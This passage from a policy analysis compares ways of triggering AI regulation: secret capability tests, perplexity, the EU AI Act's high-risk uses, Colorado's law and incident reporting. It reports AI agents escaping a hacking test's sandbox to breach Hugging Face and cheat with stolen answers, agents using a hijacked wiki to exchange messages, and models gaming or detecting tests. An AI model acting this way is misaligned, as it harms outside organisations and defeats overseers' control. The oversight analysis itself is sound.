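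Testers also need access that only the developer can give. The public version may refuse to hack, in which case testing it measures its refusals rather than its hacking ability. A thorough test requires a version without safeguards, and preferably the developer's advice on how to get the best performance from it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, didn't need permission to evaluate DeepSeek's models in 2025 because they were already available for anyone to download, and CAISI could run them on its own computers.

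The answer also comes late, as with any capability evaluation. A developer can ask about a model "under development," so testers could examine an intermediate version, but only after a good deal of training. The designation can still affect release, which is the order's main focus.

The benchmark needs constant maintenance, too, because once every new model solves a task, that task no longer separates dangerous models from others. The threshold may also have to change, because if defenders use Mythos to repair the flaws it finds, an equally capable model will pose less danger a year later. The order deals well with this, because the NSA director can change the threshold without a new law or a public comment process.

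Someone still has to choose which models to test, because the government can't run hundreds of attempts on every new model. The order leaves it to developers to start the process, so a company that doubts its model is dangerous, or would rather not know, can choose not to take part. ARI's blueprint handles this by starting with a proxy, covering developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would later adopt a capability-based definition, with technical help from CAISI. Even then, it would probably need compute or a similar measure to find models to test, as the hypothetical office of 35 people did.

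### Who can do the testing

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It reached its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Later that year, it and the British institute now called the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In their report on the Claude model, the two institutes warned that they had limited time and resources, and that more of either could have changed their conclusions. The May 2026 agreements extended CAISI's access to most of the leading American developers.

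Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in the 2024 budget, less than a tenth of what the British institute started with. The British institute has used its money to hire more than 100 technical staff, a group larger than the AI Office's regulation and safety teams combined. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It depends on companies' goodwill for access, but companies may also be franker with a tester that cannot fine them.

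The same report shows how quickly a benchmark can become too easy. Early in 2024 models completed just over 10 percent of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. The length of the tasks that models could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a task that is at the limit of models' abilities when testers design it is well within those abilities a year later. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

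The executive order does not name CAISI and gives its parent agency only an advisory role. Putting the NSA in charge makes some sense, since it already employs many people who break into computer systems and can handle classified tasks. The shortage of expertise that Guha and colleagues described is therefore probably less severe here than for a test of biological knowledge. But the NSA also exploits software flaws for espionage, which gives it an interest in early access to the best tools for finding them, so companies might trust a civilian tester more.

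The order provides no new money for testing and leaves the work subject to available funds, but it tells the government's personnel office to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The caseload should be manageable. If six companies each submitted four models a year, and a team spent 30 days on each model, two teams could keep up. But ARI expects the number of developers and significant fine-tuned versions to grow. It thinks the government is more likely to have to rely on outside examiners because of the volume of work than because of a lack of competence.

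The focus on hacking keeps the caseload down but misses other dangers. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) observed that the policy centered on cybersecurity and national security rather than on AI safety more broadly. The order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Testing for each added danger would require its own tasks, specialists and pass mark, whereas checking a compute threshold takes the same work whatever danger the legislature has in mind.

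### Whether the results can be trusted

*Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by the evaluation group METR in October 2026, assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

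METR's review assesses whether models would misbehave, while the order's benchmark measures what they can do. Whether models would misbehave is much harder to establish, and METR relied mostly on evidence about capability, which it trusted most. This supports using capability as a trigger. It also means that the review's reassurance stops holding as models improve. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An agency with only the published report would have formed too favorable a view.

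Frontier models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes it harder to infer from a test how they will behave in ordinary use.

Carmakers have exploited a predictable test before. In September 2015 EPA accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 American diesel cars that recognized the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests without describing them in advance. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, and there is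 no comparable finding against an AI developer, but secret tests and checks in ordinary use are also remedies for AI. The order keeps its benchmark secret but doesn't provide for checking the results against how a model performs after release.

### Perplexity as a cheaper measure

Testing capability would cost much less if it didn't require hackers, biologists or isolated networks. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

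A language model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

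A perplexity test would be far easier to administer than a hacking benchmark. An official could run a model on a hidden collection of recent text and get a score within hours. Perplexity also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute threshold misses. Officials would have to standardize the text and the unit of measurement. Developers split text into tokens differently, so scores per token are not comparable between models, but scores per character largely would be.

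On December 4 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, submit a version it had deliberately made worse at predicting text. Kaplan also warned that the measure would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could then stay within an agreed limit on perplexity while its models became more dangerous.

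## The EU's list of high-risk uses and its postponement

Compute thresholds, revenue thresholds and capability tests sort models or the companies that build them. Most of the EU AI Act instead sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk even if it is small, cheap and less capable than a free chatbot at every other task. Newsom asked for a similar approach when he vetoed SB 1047. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law postponed them until December 2027 or later, largely because the technical standards and many of the national regulators were not ready.

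### Two ways to be high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, a system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, border control, and justice and elections. The employment uses include filtering job applications, and the essential services uses include credit scoring. Some of what banks and police forces do with AI is not on the list. Software that detects financial fraud, for example, is not high-risk merely because it evaluates people's finances.

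Article 6 also covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, but only within the eight areas. Adding an area would require new legislation.

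### How a provider classifies its own system

The provider decides whether its system is high-risk, with no official ruling in advance, and the answer depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. The Commission published draft guidelines on this in May 2026, three months after the Act's deadline for them. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the guidelines, the intended purpose is the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. The European Commission (2026) notes in the draft that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

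A provider whose system has a use listed in Annex III can still conclude that it is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm because it only

- performs a narrow procedural task,
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished,
- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing human judgment, or
- prepares for an assessment that comes later.

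The exemption is never available for profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as someone's reliability or performance at work.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the postponement, would have abolished this registration. The legislature kept it but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarize why they think the exemption applies or list the countries where they sell the system. An official can still see from the entry which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but has to request the reasoning separately and can't tell whether the system is sold in their country.

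Suppose several companies build products on the same general-purpose model, and each product can read a CV.

| Product | Stated purpose | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Drafting, summarizing and translating documents | Not high-risk |
| CV formatter | Copying details from CVs into a standard template | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task; the provider must document and register it |
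| CV screener | Scoring and ranking applicants | High-risk; the exemption is unavailable because scoring applicants is profiling |
| Office assistant that an employer sets up to rank applicants | The employer has given it a new purpose | High-risk, with the employer as provider |

The underlying model could rank applicants in all four cases, so testing its capabilities would not tell them apart. The screener's seller also can't avoid the high-risk category by promising that a recruiter will make the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a way to comply with the rules, with no effect on classification.

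The office assistant is difficult to classify. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, advises that providers must describe a multi-purpose system's possible uses consistently in all their materials. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service will not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the company's marketing invites high-risk uses. But a seller that never mentions recruitment, and excludes it in its terms, has a good case that its assistant is not high-risk.

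Article 25 of the Act then makes the employer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A company with 40 employees that asks a chatbot to rank 200 applicants is unlikely to know this. It may also get little help from the chatbot's seller, which doesn't have to hand over technical documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

### What the list requires of governments

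The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. For example, a system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards organizations are supposed to work out what this means in practice and publish it as harmonized standards. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Until the standards exist, each provider and authority has to interpret "appropriate" for itself.

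Each member state must also name two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent laboratories and certification companies that assess systems before sale. Once approved, they are called notified bodies (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. It can demand documents, data sets and source code, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

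Notified bodies assess regulated products and some biometric systems, but not most of the uses listed in Annex III. A company that sells CV-screening software decides whether the software is covered and then certifies its own compliance. The first outsider to examine the software may be the market surveillance authority, which does so only if it has a reason to.

Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority. Another 12 had named one or announced plans, and six had named none. Of the five most populous members, only Italy had finished, and Germany, France, Spain and Poland still had legislation pending.

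Other counts differ widely. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists contact points for only eight states and marks three of those as awaiting final adoption. It understates progress, because it gives none for Denmark and Hungary, which had already named theirs in national law. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries. That count includes Austrian and Belgian bodies that the Future of Life Institute described in June as expected but not yet appointed. The law firm CMS gives a far higher figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, presumably because it counts the many bodies that already inspect products.

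None of these counts measures the authorities' capacity. The Act requires member states to give them adequate money, staff and technical resources, but a government can name an existing agency without hiring anyone who has examined an AI system. The Future of Life Institute records which bodies are legally responsible but not how many people they employ.

### The Digital Omnibus

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives lack of readiness as the reason for the postponement. Its preamble says that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and their systems for assessing compliance. Starting on time would have raised companies' costs significantly. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

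The duties for Annex III uses now begin on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Those for AI in regulated products begin on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to decide in 2027 whether to postpone the duties again.

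Limited capacity was probably not the only reason for the delay. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarizes a New York Times investigation that also attributed it to fears about European competitiveness. The delay is also a blunt way to deal with a shortage of staff, because it postponed the high-risk duties for police forces and exam-scoring software alike. The EU could have started with a few uses and the best-prepared national regulators, much as EPA had its permitting agencies start with the largest polluters and left the small ones for later.

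Systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Selling one unit also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could release a CV screener in November 2027 and keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the requirements. This rewards companies for launching early and avoiding significant design changes. The exemption may not last long for software built on a general-purpose model, because the model's developer will eventually retire it, and replacing it could well count as a significant change. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

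The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component." A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety does not qualify. For example, lift software that stops the doors from closing on someone would qualify, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not.

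A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, however the provider describes it. Software that makes a gas boiler more efficient would therefore be a safety component if a fault could fill a house with carbon monoxide. This part of the definition is harder to game than intended purpose, because an engineer can investigate what happens when a component fails without relying on the company's marketing, but it takes more expertise to apply.

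The Omnibus also made the AI Office, instead of national authorities, responsible for supervising AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and AI systems built on a model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions.

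In the CV example, a national authority supervises a start-up that builds a screener on another company's model. If the model's developer sells an identical screener, the AI Office supervises the developer. National authorities normally still supervise the employers that use either product. A national authority that suspects the developer of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

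Centralization means that 27 countries don't each have to understand the same large developer. The European Commission estimated that the AI Office's new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of them redeployed internally. The remaining 38 match the number of extra posts it had asked for by mid-2026.

### Sector knowledge and a very large caseload

Rules triggered by how AI is used let governments rely on regulators that already know the field. Finland has given supervisory roles to its medicines and energy agencies, and the Dutch government has proposed doing the same for its financial markets authority. Cabas Arráiz found that two thirds of the countries in the database divide the work among existing bodies. A medicines agency may have few AI specialists, but it knows how hospitals use devices and what happens when one fails. The advantage is probably smaller for hiring, where few officials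 have experience inspecting recruitment software.

Dividing the work also creates coordination problems. Ireland named 15 market surveillance authorities. A company that sells the same CV formatter across the EU could find that one country accepts it as a narrow procedural task and another does not.

People affected by a use can sometimes report it, whereas hardly anyone outside a developer can observe a training run. The European Commission calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement. But a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. The Act requires employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system, so if the provider has wrongly classified its screening software as exempt, applicants may never get the notice that would have prompted a complaint.

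The number of regulated parties is a greater difficulty. Thousands of companies can build products on general-purpose models, and any employer can turn a general assistant into a hiring tool. Registration makes part of this manageable. If providers registered 5,000 exemptions and an official needed two days to check each one, the work would take about 45 staff-years, or fewer than two people per member state for a year. But checking the register will not reveal a company that decided Annex III did not apply to it at all, since it has nothing to register. New York City had the same "null compliance" problem with its hiring law.

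Self-classification also makes the rules easy to game. Nvidia had to slow down a chip to avoid the 2022 export controls, but a software company may only have to rewrite its marketing material. The need to attract customers limits this, because a company that wants to sell CV-screening software has to tell recruiters what it does. The limit is much weaker for a general assistant, which sells well without any mention of recruitment.

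Regulating uses also misses dangers that arise before anyone puts a system to use. Someone could steal an unreleased model, or the model could escape from a test, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. The list, like the approach Newsom favored, would do little to stop someone from using a chatbot to design a pathogen.

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that most of the harm AI does today comes from how people use it, for example to decide on loan applications. The European Commission justifies the Act partly with the example of a person who is unfairly disadvantaged when applying for a job or public benefits and cannot find out why. This kind of harm depends on the decision the software influences. A small statistical model can cause it as easily as a frontier model can, so a compute threshold would miss nearly all of these cases.

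This is a strong argument for having a list like Annex III, but not for relying on one alone. Rules on unfair credit decisions need a different trigger from rules on stolen models, and the AI Act has both kinds. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface makes a similar point about ChatGPT, which the Commission has designated a very large online search engine. According to Uuk's summary of her analysis, the EU's law on online platforms covers how people use the service, while the AI Act is still needed to impose duties on the model's developer.

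### Colorado's version

Colorado passed the first US law with broad duties for developers and users of "high-risk" AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June 30, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The original law never took effect because Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, which begins on January 1, 2027.

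Colorado's new law kept a trigger based on use, according to the General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential public services. The duties changed much more. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes a move from a broad governance framework, including risk management, to notice, recordkeeping and human review. The privacy group EPIC stresses in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill repealed significant portions of the original law and delayed protection again.

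Colorado reduced what covered companies must do, while the EU kept most of its duties and gave everyone more time. Lighter duties suit a trigger that covers so many businesses, because an official can check whether an employer sent a notice far more easily than whether it managed its risks well. But industry criticism and the federal lawsuit also pressured Colorado, so the change is weak evidence that the state could not have administered the original law.

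The two triggers also differ in what an official must examine. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, coverage depends on how someone uses the software. An employer that ranks applicants with a general office assistant cannot avoid coverage by citing the seller's brochure. However, an official may have to work out how much the ranking mattered. If the employer interviewed only the top 20 of 500 applicants, the ranking clearly mattered. If a recruiter read every application and glanced at the scores afterward, the official would need records or testimony to decide. In the EU, the official can usually start with the provider's documents, and the recruiter's role does not affect the classification.

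## Incident reporting: duties that begin when something has gone wrong

Use-based rules require officials to find thousands of companies before any harm is known. Incident reporting duties begin with an event, so the regulator doesn't have to predict which models are dangerous or test them. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report certain incidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California had the only state reporting law in force, and a California official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

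### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury; or
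- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit that behavior.

The first three require actual harm. For the second, the harm must presumably reach the scale that defines a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign government copied a frontier model's parameters in March and used them in a deadly attack in November, the theft would not become reportable until November. With an earlier report, officials could have warned likely targets before the attack.

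Models below the compute threshold fall outside the definition, although California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving them.

The EU AI Act defines "serious incidents" more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health (even to one person), serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay," according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The voluntary code of practice replaces that phrase with fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it.

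ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the shortest and longest reporting deadlines: two days for disrupted infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
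|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
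| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| Required follow-up | None | None | None | Updates every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution |

The 24-hour rule gives limited early warning because it applies only to an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. In most cases, someone must have been hurt before the duty to warn of further danger begins. Only the category for deceptive models can apply before anyone is hurt.

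The starting point of each deadline matters as much as its length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that is still deciding whether an event qualifies can argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. The Illinois General Assembly prevented this argument by starting the 72 hours when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same test but adds an alternative, 72 hours from a "determination" that one has occurred. A company that learned the facts on Monday and made its determination on Friday might claim the later deadline. The office could presumably settle by rule which deadline applies.

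### What happens after a report

A state report needs little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain statement of what happened. In California and New York, it also covers whether the developer was using the model internally. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), the EU code requires a company to describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action.

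California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports developers send and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. SB 53 does not give the office power to demand more detail, inspect the model or order a fix. Developers may amend their reports but don't have to. New York's office has more discretion because it can consider additional requirements by rule, including information about what a company did after an incident.

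The AI Office can use its formal powers to follow up on an incident report filed in the EU. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that these reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but according to act legal it is doubtful whether this will hold in practice, and a company's lawyers may doubt it too.

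The states have set a very narrow trigger for incident reporting. Having to file a report is a light consequence, which usually justifies a broad trigger, because an unnecessary report takes the company an hour or two.

All three states allow a federal reporting system to replace their own if it is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but California would not, so its emergency office could stop receiving reports.

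### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion took place between July 9 and July 13, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Hugging Face's staff detected it and shut it down. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had also told law enforcement. At that point it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was.

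On July 21, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents had been taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and had left the test's isolated environment. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

The table applies each law to these events. The third column shows when a report would have been due if the event had qualified and the law had been in force. It counts from July 21 because OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by that day at the latest.

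| Law | In force in July 2026? | Latest due date | Did the event qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | August 5 | No, according to a state official |
| New York | No, starts January 2027 | July 24 | Same definition as California |
| Illinois | No, signed July 6 and starts January 2027 | July 24 | Same definition as California |
| EU | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | July 26, for a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable |

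Nobody was injured, so under the state definition only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, which could count as deception, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, since the damage was limited and fell far short of mass casualties.

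The incident was arguably reportable, because SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and this was one. But a company would find plenty of support for not reporting it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the law's exception when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deceptive behavior and appears in only one of the four categories.

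On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. By then the public had known about OpenAI's role for 20 days. Even if the event had qualified, OpenAI could have waited until August 5 to report it.

The EU's rules fit the event better, because the code treats cyberattacks as a separate category. OpenAI had signed the code, and the government had approved GPT-5.6 for a broad launch the day before the intrusion began. It is less clear whether the rules covered the unreleased model, because the Act excludes research before release. The AI Office would also have had to decide whether access to datasets and credentials amounted to serious harm. KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities,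 which may or may not have included the AI Office.

The European Commission has confirmed receiving an OpenAI report about a different event, in which the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came "without undue delay." The filing suggests that a company may report an event to the Commission that would be far below the American threshold.

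The reporting rule had little to do with what followed in California. The attorney general's investigation began after OpenAI had published its own account. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53.

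### Noticing, classifying and disclosing

An incident trigger takes little work for the agency to administer. With perhaps ten companies covered and such a high threshold, the California office might receive no reports in most years, and a clerk could log any that came. The company has the harder job of noticing the event, deciding whether it qualifies and reporting it to the state.

The July intrusion shows how each step can fail. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first, and OpenAI's public account came eight days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face could have used Cal OES's reporting portal under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), which accepts reports from the public, but it did not yet know whose models were involved. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily, which a company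 with more damaging facts to disclose might not have done.

A company can also report fewer incidents by looking for them less carefully, which is probably the easiest way to game this trigger. A developer that keeps few logs of its internal tests will discover few incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The objection is to the whole law, but it applies especially to incidents, because outsiders can see when a safety framework is missing from a website but not when an incident report is missing from a confidential file.

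Arnold and Llerena identify a more basic problem with the state definition. To know whether it must report, a developer has to determine whether a model was deceptive or an event points to greater danger, but officials want the reports so that they can answer those same questions. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even without harm. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure.

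This would easily cover the Hugging Face intrusion. But "unexpected" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and cautious companies would interpret it differently from bold ones. This is partly why Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have rulemaking power, which would let officials refine the list as they learn which events matter.

### Crash reports for automated cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has used a trigger with much simpler conditions. In June 2021, its Standing General Order required 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

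A company had to report a crash within one day if the system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies also had to report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems once a month. Nobody had to decide whether the software was at fault. A hospital record or a towing receipt is enough to establish most of these conditions, and police, insurers and bystanders often have evidence of their own.

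NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems and 130 involving automated driving systems over about ten months. The total has since grown to thousands.

NHTSA's crash counts are a poor way to compare companies. Tesla accounted for 273 of the first 392 reported driver-assistance crashes, but its cars send data to the company automatically, while many other manufacturers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The reports also don't include how far each company's cars have driven, so a high count may reflect a large fleet. Several companies may report the same crash, NHTSA does not verify every report before publishing it, and companies can ask it to keep their crash descriptions confidential. A count of AI incidents would likewise make developers that monitor their models well look worse.

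The reports have still been useful for deciding what to investigate. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after it found four reported crashes that happened in fog, sun glare or other poor visibility while the company's driver-assistance software was on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA could act on four reports because it has investigators and the power to demand records and seek recalls. California's emergency office would have to pass a comparable set of AI reports to someone else.

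NHTSA has also penalized a company for an incomplete report. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and submit a plan for better reporting. That November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report.

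Cruise had noticed the crash and classified it correctly, and the case depended on a detail missing from its report that video could prove. For an AI incident, the equivalent evidence is usually in logs that only the developer holds. A state that receives a "short and plain statement" and can't ask for the logs has little chance of finding an omission.

NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025. It gave companies five days to report serious crashes instead of one. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash if its only qualifying result was a towed vehicle, and they had to report lesser crashes of automated driving systems only if property damage exceeded $1,000. This reduced the paperwork but also excluded some of the milder crashes that can reveal a pattern before anyone dies. NHTSA could make these changes by amending its own order, while California's emergency office has to wait for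 the legislature to make such changes.

Like the order, an AI law could list facts that a company can establish quickly. It could require a report when a model reaches a network its developer meant to keep it off, when a model enters another organization's computers without permission, when a copy of a model's parameters leaves the company's control, or when the developer shuts a model down because of something it did. The July intrusion would have met at least two of these conditions, whatever anyone thought about deception. Companies could report the serious events within days and the rest in a monthly batch.

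### Near misses and whistleblowers

Most warning signs cause no harm. On July 20, the day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, The Next Web reports. All these disclosures were voluntary, and KQED points out that other developers may have had similar incidents without disclosing them.

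Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. They send about 100,000 reports a year. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that someone reports within ten days, which gives people a reason to report events that nobody else would have discovered. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting AI companies combine and anonymize some of their reports.

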